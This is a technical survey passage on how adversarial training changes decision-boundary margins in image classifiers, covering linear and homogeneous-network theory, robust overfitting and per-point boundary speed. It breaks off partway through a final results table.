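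### What a fixed budget guarantees

Standard adversarial training searches for the perturbation within ε that gives the lowest logit margin, not for $x^*$. If an update raises this lowest value above its previous value, $m$, no perturbation within ε can now bring the logit margin down to $m$, so the distance from the image to the surface $\phi = m$ has grown beyond ε. Whether that helps depends on which side of the decision boundary, $\phi = 0$, this surface lies.

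If ε is below the point's margin, $m$ is positive and the surface lies between the image and the boundary, so its distance from the image is a lower bound on the margin. If ε is above the margin, $m$ is negative and the surface lies beyond the boundary, so its distance is only an upper bound. If ε equals the margin, the surface coincides with the boundary and the update enlarges the margin itself.

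Suppose the logit margin depends only on the perturbation size $s$, in units of 1/255, and the budget is 8. The table shows three possible updates.

| $\phi$ before | $\phi$ after | Lowest $\phi$ within budget | Distance to old lowest value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 − s | 5.5 − s | −4 → −2.5 | 8 → 9.5 | 4 → 5.5 |
| 4 − s | 1.5 − 0.5s | −4 → −2.5 | 8 → 11 | 4 → 3 |
| 12 − s | 22.5 − 2.25s | 4 → 4.5 | 8 → 8.2 | 12 → 10 |

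In the top two rows, the same vulnerable point's worst case improves by the same amount, but its margin grows in one row and shrinks in the other. The bottom row starts with a safe point, whose margin also shrinks but can't fall to 8 or below as long as the worst case improves. So the analysis guarantees that a safe point stays safe at the training budget. It gives no guarantee about the margin of a point that is vulnerable at that budget, which by definition falls under the upper-bound case.

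All this assumes that the attack finds the true worst case, that the loss is minus the logit margin, and that the update improves the worst case for the point in question. For cross-entropy, Ding and colleagues replaced the highest wrong-class logit with the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the wrong-class logits. With ten classes, this "soft" logit margin is at most log 9 (about 2.2) below the ordinary one, and it reaches zero where the true class has a probability of one half. For any single image, lowering the cross-entropy moves the parameters in the same direction as raising the soft margin. The lower-bound guarantee therefore holds when ε is no greater than the distance to the nearest input where the true class's probability drops to one half. That distance can be shorter than the margin, so some points that are safe at ε also lack the guarantee.

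The analysis suggests starting with a small budget and increasing it, since early in training almost every margin is below a large ε. Ding and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞. With a fixed budget of 24/255, the network reached 10.9% accuracy on clean images, which is about chance. When they raised the budget linearly from zero over 50 epochs, it reached 58.4% on clean images and 41.1% under attacks of size 8/255. This fits the prediction, although the fixed-budget network learned almost nothing and may have failed for other reasons.

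### Where training ends up for linear classifiers

Other theorems describe the end point of training instead of a single update. They are most complete for two-class linear classifiers with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ and a boundary through the origin, trained on data that some such boundary separates perfectly. Many boundaries then fit the training data, but gradient descent tends towards one of them, which is called implicit bias.

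The exponential loss, $\exp(-y_i\, w \cdot x_i)$, keeps falling as the weights grow, and the points nearest the boundary come to dominate it. If the weight vector has length 10, a point at distance 1 contributes $e^{-10}$ and a point at distance 2 contributes $e^{-20}$, which is about 22,000 times smaller. Further training therefore reduces the loss almost entirely through the nearest points. The direction of $w$ converges to the one that maximises the smallest ℓ2 margin, which is the direction a support vector machine finds. The logistic loss leads to the same limit.

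For a linear classifier, an attack with budget ε lowers every $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$ by the same amount, ε times the dual norm of $w$. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that under ℓ2 attacks, training still converges to the direction that maximises the smallest ℓ2 margin, as it does without attacks. This requires ε to be below γ, the maximum value of that margin.

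Moving towards that limit can enlarge some points' margins while shrinking others. Let A be the point (1, 3) with label +1, and B the point (−1, 1) with label −1. Starting from the weight direction (0.8, 0.6), the margins are 2.6 for A and 0.2 for B. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), where both margins are 1. B's margin has grown fivefold, but A's has fallen from 2.6 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 2 can now change A's classification and previously could not. This can happen because the maximum-margin solution makes the smallest margin as large as possible and only requires the other margins to stay at or above that level.

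When ε is below γ, every training point ends up with a margin above ε, so the margin of every point that was vulnerable at that training budget has grown. When ε is above γ, no linear classifier can protect every training point. Li and colleagues showed that adversarial training then has a finite solution, equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the dual norm of the weights. Their result does not establish which points stay vulnerable or whether their margins grow.

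Under ℓ∞ attacks, gradient descent converges to a mixture of two norms:

$$\max_{\|w\|_2 = 1} \; \min_i \; \big( y_i\, w \cdot x_i - \varepsilon \|w\|_1 \big).$$

Every training point gets an ℓ∞ margin of at least ε, but the smallest ℓ∞ margin is generally not as large as it could be. It approaches the maximum only as ε rises towards γ, now measured in ℓ∞. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) traces this shortfall to the optimiser. Gradient descent measures the size of an update in ℓ2, so the formula contains the constraint $\|w\|_2 = 1$ whatever norm the attacker uses. A method that measures updates in ℓ1, such as coordinate descent, would replace this with $\|w\|_1 = 1$. The attack term would then be constant, and training would maximise the smallest ℓ∞ margin.

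Larger training margins in the attacker's norm don't always carry over to new data. Tsilivis and colleagues derived generalisation bounds for ℓ∞ attacks that favour the ℓ1 solution when the labels depend on only a few input values, and the ℓ2 solution when the labels depend on many values and each input has only a few nonzero values.

### How fast the margin gets there

Convergence in the limit is of little use if it takes too long. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, compared how many steps gradient descent needs to give every point an ℓ2 margin of at least ε, where ε is below γ. Ordinary training can need a number of steps exponential in 1/(γ − ε), while a polynomial number is enough when training uses adversarial examples.

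The gradient steps matter as much as the adversarial examples. Charles and colleagues also considered training that, in each round, picks any classifier that fits all the original points and the adversarial examples found so far. In the worst case, the resulting classifiers can still have small margins after a number of rounds exponential in the input dimension.

Reaching the maximum-margin direction is harder. For ℓ2 attacks, Li and colleagues proved that the error after $T$ steps is roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, compared with $1/\log T$ for ordinary training, but only if ε is very close to γ, and closer still for larger $T$. Their ℓ∞ result had a slower rate and required step sizes exponentially small in the square root of the dimension. For 3,072-dimensional inputs, the step size would be about $10^{-24}$ if the constant in the exponent were 1.

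Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed this restriction for ℓ∞ attacks on logistic regression. As long as some boundary separates the data at the training budget, gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the same mixed-norm direction. After $t$ steps, the error shrinks in proportion to $\ln\ln t / \ln t$, and they showed that it shrinks no faster on a dataset of two points. That expression is 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

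The loss behaves less predictably. In ordinary logistic regression with a large step size, the loss may go up and down at first but eventually falls at every step. Feng and Paudice constructed cases of adversarial training in which it rises infinitely often, and in which no constant step size brings it below a fixed level by step $T$. Each of these datasets has only one point, with one input value of 2 and $16T^4$ values so small that the attacker can reverse their signs. The weights on the small values keep overshooting zero, and their combined effect outweighs the progress on the large value. Since there is only one point, a conflict between points can't be the cause.

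For $T$ = 1,000, the construction needs 16 trillion input values, so it is a worst case unlike any image dataset. A rise in the worst-case loss also doesn't prove that the margin shrank, because the size of the weights changes too. But the construction does rule out a general theorem that the loss of adversarial training eventually falls at every step, even for a linear classifier.

### Parameter size is not input distance

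For deep networks, the best-known theorem is by Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by $k$ multiplies its output by $k^L$ for some fixed $L$. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. For a network with two classes and a single output $\Phi$, the sign of which gives the label, Lyu and Li defined the normalised margin as

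$$\bar\gamma(\theta) = \min_i \frac{y_i\, \Phi(\theta; x_i)}{\|\theta\|_2^L}.$$

The normalised margin $\bar\gamma$ is the smallest logit margin on the training set divided by a power of the parameters' norm. Lyu and Li showed that, in ordinary training, once the network has fitted all its training data, a smoothed version of $\bar\gamma$ never decreases and the direction of the parameters approaches a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem of maximising $\bar\gamma$. Such a point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be even a local optimum. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) covers two other optimisers, and its guarantee is also limited to KKT points.

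Lyu and Li pointed out that $\bar\gamma$ divided by a Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the ℓ2 input margin, and in their experiments longer training noticeably improved ℓ2 robustness. But a lower bound can rise while the margin falls, and a network can have a large normalised margin but small input margins.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,024 images of 3,072 numbers each, half in each class. The images are all at right angles to one another and have length √3,072, or about 55.4. Two networks, each with one hidden layer, output exactly 1 for every positive image and −1 for every negative one. The first has a separate hidden unit for each image, while the second has only two hidden units, one tuned to the sum of the positive images and the other to the sum of the negative images.

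| | One unit per image | Two shared units |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared parameters | 2,049 | 2.33 |
| Normalised margin | 0.0005 | 0.43 |
| ℓ2 input margin of each image | above 13.8 | 1.73 |

The shared network has a normalised margin almost 900 times larger, yet its boundary is at least eight times closer to every image. Each unit handles 512 images, so the network needs few parameters, but this sharing also lets an attacker change the label of every positive image with the same perturbation, which subtracts a little of each positive image and adds a little of each negative one. The opposite perturbation changes the label of every negative image.

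*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that ordinary training has this weakness in general for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, on similar data. Suppose the training points are nearly orthogonal, neither class is too rare and there are not too many points. Then, at every KKT point, a perturbation of size at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the label of every training point, where $d$ is the dimension and $m$ is the number of points. A network with one hidden unit per training point would withstand perturbations proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. The result holds for any number of hidden units and any initialisation from which training reaches zero loss.

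For exactly orthogonal images of CIFAR-10's size, the theorem covers at most 1,024 points, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Vardi and colleagues extended the theorem to larger datasets in which only a limited number of points attain the smallest logit margin. In their experiments, the same perturbation also changed almost all labels on datasets much larger than the theorem allows. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for clustered data, where the trained networks were accurate on new data but not robust.

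Adversarial training changes the problem, because the logit margin now has to be positive at perturbed images. *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Lyu and Zhu, 2022) proves that homogeneous networks trained on ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks converge in direction to a KKT point of the problem of maximising the margin on adversarial examples. This margin is again normalised by the parameters. But if the logit margin is positive at the worst perturbation within ε, then the input margin exceeds ε, however large the parameters are. The theorem covers perturbations from PGD and the fast gradient sign method, which may miss the worst one. It also does not establish how far beyond ε the boundary ends up.

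### A slow case with two neurons

Even where maximising the normalised margin does maximise the input margin, gradient descent may take very long. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, from March 2026, proves this for ordinary training of about the smallest ReLU network possible. The network has one input and two hidden units,

$$\Phi(x) = \max(0,\, w_1 x + b_1) - \max(0,\, w_2 x + b_2),$$

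and two training points, −1 with a negative label and 1 with a positive one. The best boundary is at 0, where both margins are 1. Once the loss is below 0.5, gradient descent with a fixed step size of at most 0.5 does converge to that boundary. For almost every starting point, however, the gap between the smaller margin and 1 shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$.

This is because the boundary's position late in training is $(b_2 - b_1)/(w_1 - w_2)$, where the numerator settles at a constant that depends on the initial parameters and the denominator grows only like $\ln t$. In simulations with standard random initialisation, about a tenth of the successful runs had a numerator of at least 1. Such a run needs a denominator of about 100 to bring the margin within 0.01 of its maximum, which takes on the order of $e^{100}$, or $10^{43}$, steps.

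The network can also start at the optimum and leave it. If both biases are zero and the weights have the right signs, the boundary starts at 0. Unequal weights then push it away during early training, and it returns at the logarithmic rate. With two points on a line and the boundary between them, the two margins add up to 2, so each of these movements enlarges one margin by as much as it shrinks the other.

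How much this matters in practice depends on the margin needed. For one range of initial weights and a step size of 0.3, the paper's explicit bound guarantees a shortfall of only about 1% of the best margin after a million steps. The network was also trained without adversarial examples. Charles and colleagues showed that, in the linear case, training with adversarial examples reaches a given margin below the maximum much faster, but none of these results establishes the same speed-up for the two-neuron network.

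### Individual points in deep networks

The guarantees about end points apply when the network classifies every training image correctly under all perturbations within the budget. Real training can fall far short of that. Ding and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 and estimated the margins of 500 random training images after each epoch. The margins grew on average, and some went beyond 2.5, but at the end of training 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05. That figure may include misclassified images, to which Ding and colleagues assign a margin of zero, but either way the network was not robust on those images at the training budget.

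For the correctly classified images among them, ε was at least fifty times the margin, well within the range where training controls only an upper bound. The theory is consistent with their margins having grown slowly, stayed the same or shrunk. It doesn't settle the question for new images either, because the maximum-margin theorems cover only points in the training set. At each update, the change in an image's margin depends on whether the combined gradient of the whole batch raises or lowers $\phi$ at the image's closest boundary point. No theorem so far determines which of these happens for a vulnerable image in a deep network.

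## What happens to average margins during training?

Mickisch and colleagues tracked margins during training by measuring DeepFool distances after every epoch (one pass through the training data). They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and averaged the distances over 1,000 randomly picked training and test images.

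Before the first weight update, the decision boundary was very close to almost every image. The average distance rose sharply to its peak during the first epoch, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. Training and test error fell too. The average distances for training and test images were about the same throughout.

Mickisch and colleagues considered overfitting and a lack of capacity as explanations for the shrinking margins, and doubted both. Overfitting should raise the test error, but the test error was still falling. A lack of capacity should limit the same architecture under any training method, but adversarial training kept the boundary much farther from the data. The argument against a lack of capacity is most convincing on MNIST, where the adversarially trained network also reached almost zero error, so it hadn't sacrificed accuracy for larger margins.

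Adversarial training replaced half of each batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance still fell, but the decline began later and was much smaller than under standard training. On MNIST, the average ℓ∞ distance rose steadily and the average ℓ2 distance rose slightly, to nearly twice its level under standard training. The training attack used the ℓ∞ norm, so on these datasets the gain carried over to ℓ2.

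### What the falling average includes

These averages include misclassified images, for which the distance is measured to the nearest input with a different label. On average, misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and the boundary kept moving toward them under both kinds of training. This is desirable because the boundary has to pass over a misclassified image before the network can classify it correctly.

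The average margin can fall during training even if no correctly classified image gets closer to the boundary. Suppose nine correct images have margins of 1 and a tenth, misclassified, lies 0.3 from the boundary. Training moves the boundary past the tenth image, which becomes correct with a margin of 0.1, and leaves the other nine margins unchanged. The average distance over all ten images falls from 0.93 to 0.91, and the average margin of the correct images falls from 1 to 0.91.

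Newly correct images can lower the average margin only so far. If accuracy rises from 85% to 92% and every newly correct image has a margin of zero, the average over correct images falls by 7/92, or about 8%. A larger fall means that margins also shrank among images the network already classified correctly. Mickisch and colleagues concluded from their histograms that newly correct images could not explain the whole shift. On MNIST, where few errors remained to correct, the average still fell slightly after the first epoch.

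The study has other weaknesses. DeepFool's margin estimate could fall partly because the attack works better on the later network. The networks were small, and the adversarial training covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The paper is a self-described work in progress that leaves the CIFAR-10 results for a later version.

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, applied the same measurement to finished CIFAR-10 networks. These are the average ℓ2 distances:

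| Network | Standard training | ℓ2 adversarial training | ℓ∞ adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 1.37 | 1.18 |

Three of the four adversarially trained networks have much larger average margins than their standard counterparts. The exception is the ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ attacks. Its average margin is smaller than the standard ResNet-18's, even though it was more accurate under an ℓ2 PGD attack (55% versus 27%). These two results are hard to reconcile, and Garaev and colleagues questioned whether DeepFool distances are a reliable test.

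### The smallest margin and the average

Wu and Yu (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that training raises the minimum margin at the expense of the average, which may explain the fall under standard training. They define an image's margin as its distance to the boundary, made negative if the image is misclassified. The minimum margin is the smallest signed value in the dataset, but the average ignores the signs, so it is the same kind of average that Mickisch and colleagues used.

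In their cleanest experiment, they trained a linear classifier by logistic regression to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. A linear boundary separates these images perfectly, and the formula for linear classifiers gives every margin exactly. The minimum margin rose towards the value a support vector machine would reach. The average margin dropped sharply in the early epochs and kept falling after the training error had reached zero. Test error never rose, which is further evidence against overfitting.

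In the linear case, a short calculation shows why an early peak is likely. For a boundary through the origin, the average signed margin is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{y_i\, w \cdot x_i}{\|w\|_2} = \frac{w \cdot \mu}{\|w\|_2}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i.$$

The average signed margin is largest when $w$ points along $\mu$. If the weights start at zero, the first full gradient step of logistic regression points exactly along $\mu$, because at zero weights every image has the same influence on the gradient. Further training turns $w$ towards the maximum-margin direction, which cannot raise the average signed margin any further.

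The earlier pair of points, A = (1, 3) with label +1 and B = (−1, 1) with label −1, has $\mu$ = (1, 1). After the first step, A's margin is 2.83 and B lies exactly on the boundary, so the average margin is 1.41. In the maximum-margin direction, (1, 0), both margins are 1. The minimum margin therefore rises from 0 to 1, while the average falls by 29%.

Wu and Yu found the same pattern in five of six further models. These were a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. The exception was the convolutional network on MNIST, whose average margin stayed between 0.94 and 1.08 instead of steadily falling.

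The margin estimates for the nonlinear networks are rough. For each of 500 images, Wu and Yu divided the logit gaps by the steepest gradient they found among 51,200 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 5. Most random points in such a high-dimensional ball lie near its surface, far beyond typical margins; the one-hidden-layer network's estimated average margin on CIFAR-10 was only 0.17. If the network grew steeper that far from the images, the estimates would fall even if the boundary didn't move.

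To counter the decline, Wu and Yu added a reward for large margins to the training loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(f(x_i), y_i) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \min\{\tau,\, R(x_i)\}.$$

The cap τ stops a few distant images from dominating the reward. The deep-network version replaces $R(x)$ with distances in the last hidden layer and penalises weight matrices that stretch distances, so that a large margin in that layer would imply a large one in input space.

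On CIFAR-10, combining the margin reward with the penalty on stretching raised the one-hidden-layer network's estimated average margin from 0.17 to 0.54 and lowered its clean accuracy from 54.0% to 50.4%. Accuracy under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 rose from 10.0% to 35.7%. The penalty alone raised this accuracy to 32.6%, so the margin reward contributed little to the gain.

With a convolutional network, the method did slightly better than adversarial training at a budget of 0.4 (50.0% against 47.0%) and worse at 0.2 (57.9% against 61.8%). Some of these figures, which were measured with PGD, may be too high. The standard version of this network kept 30.2% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 and 28.9% at 0.4, while the standard CIFAR-10 network that Paiton and colleagues measured kept only 1.91% at 0.25. The architectures differ, but when an undefended network's accuracy falls this little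 as the budget grows, it is typically a sign of gradient masking.

### Does the trade-off explain the fall?

Wu and Yu's account fits much of what Mickisch and colleagues saw. In both studies, the average margin peaked early and then fell, on training and test images alike, while accuracy improved. When some images are misclassified, the minimum signed margin is negative, and raising it means moving the boundary towards the misclassified image farthest from it. Mickisch and colleagues saw the boundary move closer to misclassified images as a group. But they didn't report the minimum margin, so their data can't show that its rise caused the average to fall.

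Wu and Yu's adversarially trained MNIST network also shows that the trade-off is avoidable, since its average distance grew while its error stayed close to zero. They note that the two quantities need not conflict on a highly symmetric dataset, and they present the trade-off as something they observed on real data, not as unavoidable.

Results from much longer training are harder to reconcile with the trade-off. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST without adversarial examples and tested it with an ℓ2 minimum-norm attack at five stages, from epoch 38 to epoch 10,000. The network already fitted every training image at epoch 38, and its normalised margin grew 21-fold between then and epoch 10,000. Robust accuracy improved on both training and test images, although the test curves were almost indistinguishable at small perturbation budgets. The area under a robust-accuracy curve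 equals the average margin, with misclassified images counted as zero, so the average must have risen along with the minimum.

These results are compatible if the average margin falls while the network is still learning to separate the classes and recovers long afterwards. Lyu and Li increased the learning rate as the loss shrank, which made the late phase much faster than in ordinary training. Few practitioners train for 10,000 epochs. Lyu and Li also tested input-space robustness only on MNIST.

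Outside image classification, *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports that graph neural networks, which classify items such as papers linked by citations, also became easier to attack as they trained for more epochs. It recommends stopping training when accuracy under attack peaks, provided clean accuracy has nearly levelled off.

### Robust overfitting

Under adversarial training, the margins of training images can grow while those of test images shrink. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that, beyond a certain point, further training keeps improving robustness on the training set but reduces it on the test set, which they called robust overfitting. The table gives test accuracy under PGD attack at its highest point during training and at the end. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

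| Dataset | Budget | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the loss of 8.2 percentage points means that the network classified 820 fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Over the same epochs, it classified a growing share of the training images correctly under attack. Mickisch and colleagues had found no such divergence between training and test images in standard training, and their adversarially trained networks showed no marked loss of robustness either. However, their tasks were easier, and they compared average distances to the decision boundary.

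Test robustness starts to decline soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the cut at epoch 100 briefly improved test robustness before a long decline. Gentler schedules also led to overfitting, and their best results were worse. Robust accuracy also fell with TRADES, from 55.9% to 49.4%. Larger networks were more robust, but their robustness still declined late in training.

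The simplest remedy was to stop training early. With 1,000 training images held out to choose the stopping point, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the 53.3% of its best checkpoint. Weight penalties and two common kinds of data augmentation left robust accuracy between 44.8% and 51.2% at the end of training. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave a clear further gain, to 59.8%.

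Overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compared ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and found that networks overfit severely at the larger budgets, losing test robustness, but only mildly at 2/255.

Robust accuracy at a single budget doesn't show whether the average margin falls as a network overfits. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) compared adversarially trained ResNet-18s that had overfitted to different degrees, approximating each margin by the distance to the boundary along the direction of an attack. The average margin did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones, and the smallest margin was almost zero in every network because some images always lay next to the boundary. So test robustness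 can fall without a clear change in the average margin, though measuring along a single attack direction may have hidden such a change.

The networks did differ in boundary thickness, the distance over which the predicted probabilities change from a tie to a clear preference for one class. More overfitted networks had thinner boundaries. But thickness depends on the scale of the logits. For a linear classifier, multiplying the logits by ten makes the boundary ten times thinner without moving it. A network can therefore have a thinner boundary because it is more confident, even if its margins are the same.

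Confidence on the training set does rise at the right time. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the average probability of the true class on training data rose above 0.5 after the first cut in the learning rate. More than 40% of training images reached a loss below 0.5, or a true-class probability above 0.61. If that loss is measured on the attacked images, as in adversarial training, the training attack fails on every one of these low-loss images. A training variant that perturbs the weights to raise the loss on such images kept their share at about 20% and reduced the overfitting.

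Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to networks memorising labels that assign all the probability to one class, even for hard images. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, found that the attacked images become harder to generalise from as training proceeds, because the perturbations change each time the network is updated. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) attributes the brief improvement to the cut in the learning rate and the later decline to the growing curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters.

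These accounts concern labels, data and curvature, and none predicts which test images will lose margin. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (May 2026) still described robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and averaging the weights over time only partly reduce.

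## Does adversarial training move the boundary away from each vulnerable point?

Xu and colleagues computed how fast a training update moves the decision boundary towards or away from each image. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the boundary moved away from most vulnerable points but towards nearly three in ten of them.

### Boundary speed

The calculation treats training as continuous, so the parameters follow a smooth path $\theta(t)$. For gradient descent on a loss $L$, this path satisfies $\theta'(t) = -\nabla_\theta L(\theta(t))$. A real update with learning rate $\eta$ approximately corresponds to moving along the path for a time $\eta$.

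For a correctly classified image $x$, the closest boundary point at time $t$ is $x^*(t)$, which moves as the parameters change. The margin is $R(t) = \|x^*(t) - x\|_p$, and the boundary speed $s(t)$ is its derivative. The speed is positive when the boundary is moving away from the image and negative when it is approaching.

The earlier ℓ2 derivation for MMA training extends to other norms. Differentiating the boundary condition $\phi(x^*(t), \theta(t)) = 0$ again gives

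$$\nabla_x \phi \cdot x^{*\prime}(t) + \nabla_\theta \phi \cdot \theta'(t) = 0,$$

with both gradients taken at $x^*(t)$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the distance $\|x^* - x\|_p$ with respect to $x^*$, so that $s = g \cdot x^{*\prime}(t)$. Because $x^*$ is the nearest boundary point, $g$ points straight across the boundary, in the direction in which $\phi$ falls. The gradient of a $p$-norm always has length 1 in the dual norm, which fixes its size:

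$$g = -\frac{\nabla_x \phi}{\|\nabla_x \phi\|_q}.$$

Combining the two equations gives the speed in closed form:

$$s(t) = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(x^*(t), \theta(t)) \cdot \theta'(t)}{\|\nabla_x \phi(x^*(t), \theta(t))\|_q}.$$

The numerator is the rate at which the logit margin rises at the current boundary point $x^*$, and it alone determines the sign. The denominator is the steepness of the logit margin at $x^*$, which converts a change in logits into a distance. If the logit margin at $x^*$ rises at a rate of 0.6, the boundary recedes at a speed of 0.2 where the steepness is 3, but only 0.02 where the steepness is 30. The formula does not include the change in the logit margin at the image itself, so an update can make the network more confident about an image while moving the boundary towards it.

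In ℓ∞ the distance has no gradient where several pixel values tie for the largest change, and at the closest boundary point of a photograph a great many of them do tie. The formula survives because the distance is convex. There is still a vector $g$ of the form above for which

$$R(t+h) - R(t) \;\ge\; g \cdot \big(x^*(t+h) - x^*(t)\big)$$

for small positive and negative $h$ alike. Dividing by a positive $h$ shows that the speed is at least $g \cdot x^{*\prime}$, and dividing by a negative $h$ shows that it is at most that.

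The derivation also assumes that $x^*(t)$ moves smoothly, which fails when two parts of the boundary are equally close. Suppose one part is 3 away and recedes at a speed of 0.5, while another is 3.2 away and approaches at the same speed. The margin, which is the smaller of the two distances, rises to 3.1 and then starts to fall when the closest boundary point jumps from the first part to the second. Xu and colleagues work with locally closest boundary points, which have no closer boundary point in their immediate neighbourhood. The formula describes how the part of the boundary around such a point moves, but it describes the margin only if no other part is closer.

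### Two points on opposite sides

Take the linear classifier $\phi = w \cdot x + b$ with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, whose boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 0$. Point A = (0.2, 1) belongs to the positive class and has a margin of 0.2. Point B = (−0.3, 1) belongs to the negative class and has a margin of 0.3. Raising $b$ by 0.05 shifts the boundary to $x_1 = -0.05$, and both margins become 0.25.

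The speed formula gives the same result. For each unit increase in $b$, A's logit margin, $w \cdot x + b$, rises by 1 and B's, $-(w \cdot x + b)$, falls by 1. The weight vector has length 1, so the speeds are also +1 and −1 per unit of $b$. Increasing $b$ by 0.05 therefore adds 0.05 to A's margin and takes 0.05 from B's. The match is exact here because the boundary moves in proportion to $b$.

Adversarial training makes this kind of move by itself. Suppose the attack budget is 0.4 in ℓ2, which makes both points vulnerable, and the loss is the logistic loss summed over the two points. The attack lowers A's logit margin to −0.2 and B's to −0.1. A point with logit margin $m$ under attack has weight $1/(1+e^m)$ in the gradient, which is 0.550 for A and 0.525 for B. Both points have the same closest boundary point, (0, 1), and their gradients push the boundary in opposite directions there. A's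 weight is slightly larger, so the boundary moves away from A and toward B, with speeds of +0.05 for A and −0.05 for B. The loss falls and A's smaller margin grows, but B's margin shrinks even though B is already vulnerable.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern conflicting dynamics: in a single update, the boundary moves away from some vulnerable points and towards others.

### One update, measured

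Xu and colleagues looked for it in a real network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training using ten-step PGD at 8/255. They replaced the usual batch normalisation with group normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales hidden values with the current batch's statistics during training and with stored averages afterwards, so the same parameters give two different boundaries. Group normalisation uses only the image itself, so there is a single boundary to measure.

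The measurements cover one update on one batch for each of two partly trained models. Among the points with a margin below 8/255, 28.8% had a negative speed in the first model and 29.4% in the second.

These figures show that a single update of adversarial training does not enlarge the margin of every vulnerable point. It enlarges the margin of seven in ten, so the exceptions are too common to dismiss as outliers. That is still much better than a parameter change unrelated to robustness, which would move the boundary away from only about half of the points.

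The two percentages are also similar, which suggests that the conflict isn't specific to one model. But one batch gives only a rough estimate of the share. With 100 vulnerable points, for example, the standard error would be about 4.5 percentage points.

The share of points with negative speed does not measure how much margin those points lose. Suppose seven points gain 0.1 each and three lose margin, so the share is 30%. If the three lose 0.01 each, conflicting dynamics hardly matter, but if they lose 0.3 each, the total loss exceeds the total gain.

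A single update also can't show whether the same points keep losing margin. If each vulnerable point gains one unit of margin in 71% of updates and loses one unit in the other 29%, at random, then after 100 updates the average point has gained 42 units, with a standard deviation of about 9, so practically every point is better off. If instead the same 29% of points lose a unit in every update, each of them has lost 100 units by then. The answer to whether training protects each vulnerable point is nearly opposite in the two cases, but a single update looks the same in both.

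The search for boundary points is another source of uncertainty because it can settle on a part of the boundary that isn't the closest. The measured speed then belongs to the wrong part and may have the wrong sign, which could raise or lower the share of negative speeds. The speed is also an instantaneous rate, while a real update takes a finite step, during which the closest boundary point may jump.

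### Do the losses last?

The evidence for conflicting dynamics in the strict sense still comes from one group. *Everyone Matters* (2022) reported the same conflict, but it is an earlier workshop version of the same work, not an independent replication. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, took the finding as background for a comparison of margin-based training methods, including DyART, which Xu and colleagues designed to reduce the conflict. They compared the methods by accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD, which doesn't show which way the boundary moved for a given image. No published study seems to repeat the speed measurement on another architecture or follow it through a whole training run.

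Other work tracks individual images over longer periods by checking whether each one withstands a fixed attack. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compared the checkpoint with the best robust test accuracy to the final checkpoint in each ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10. The best checkpoint typically came between epochs 100 and 120 out of 200. The table gives the share of test images in each group under a twenty-step PGD attack at 8/255, averaged over ten random seeds.

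| Test images | PGD adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Robust at both checkpoints | 34.4% | 40.2% |
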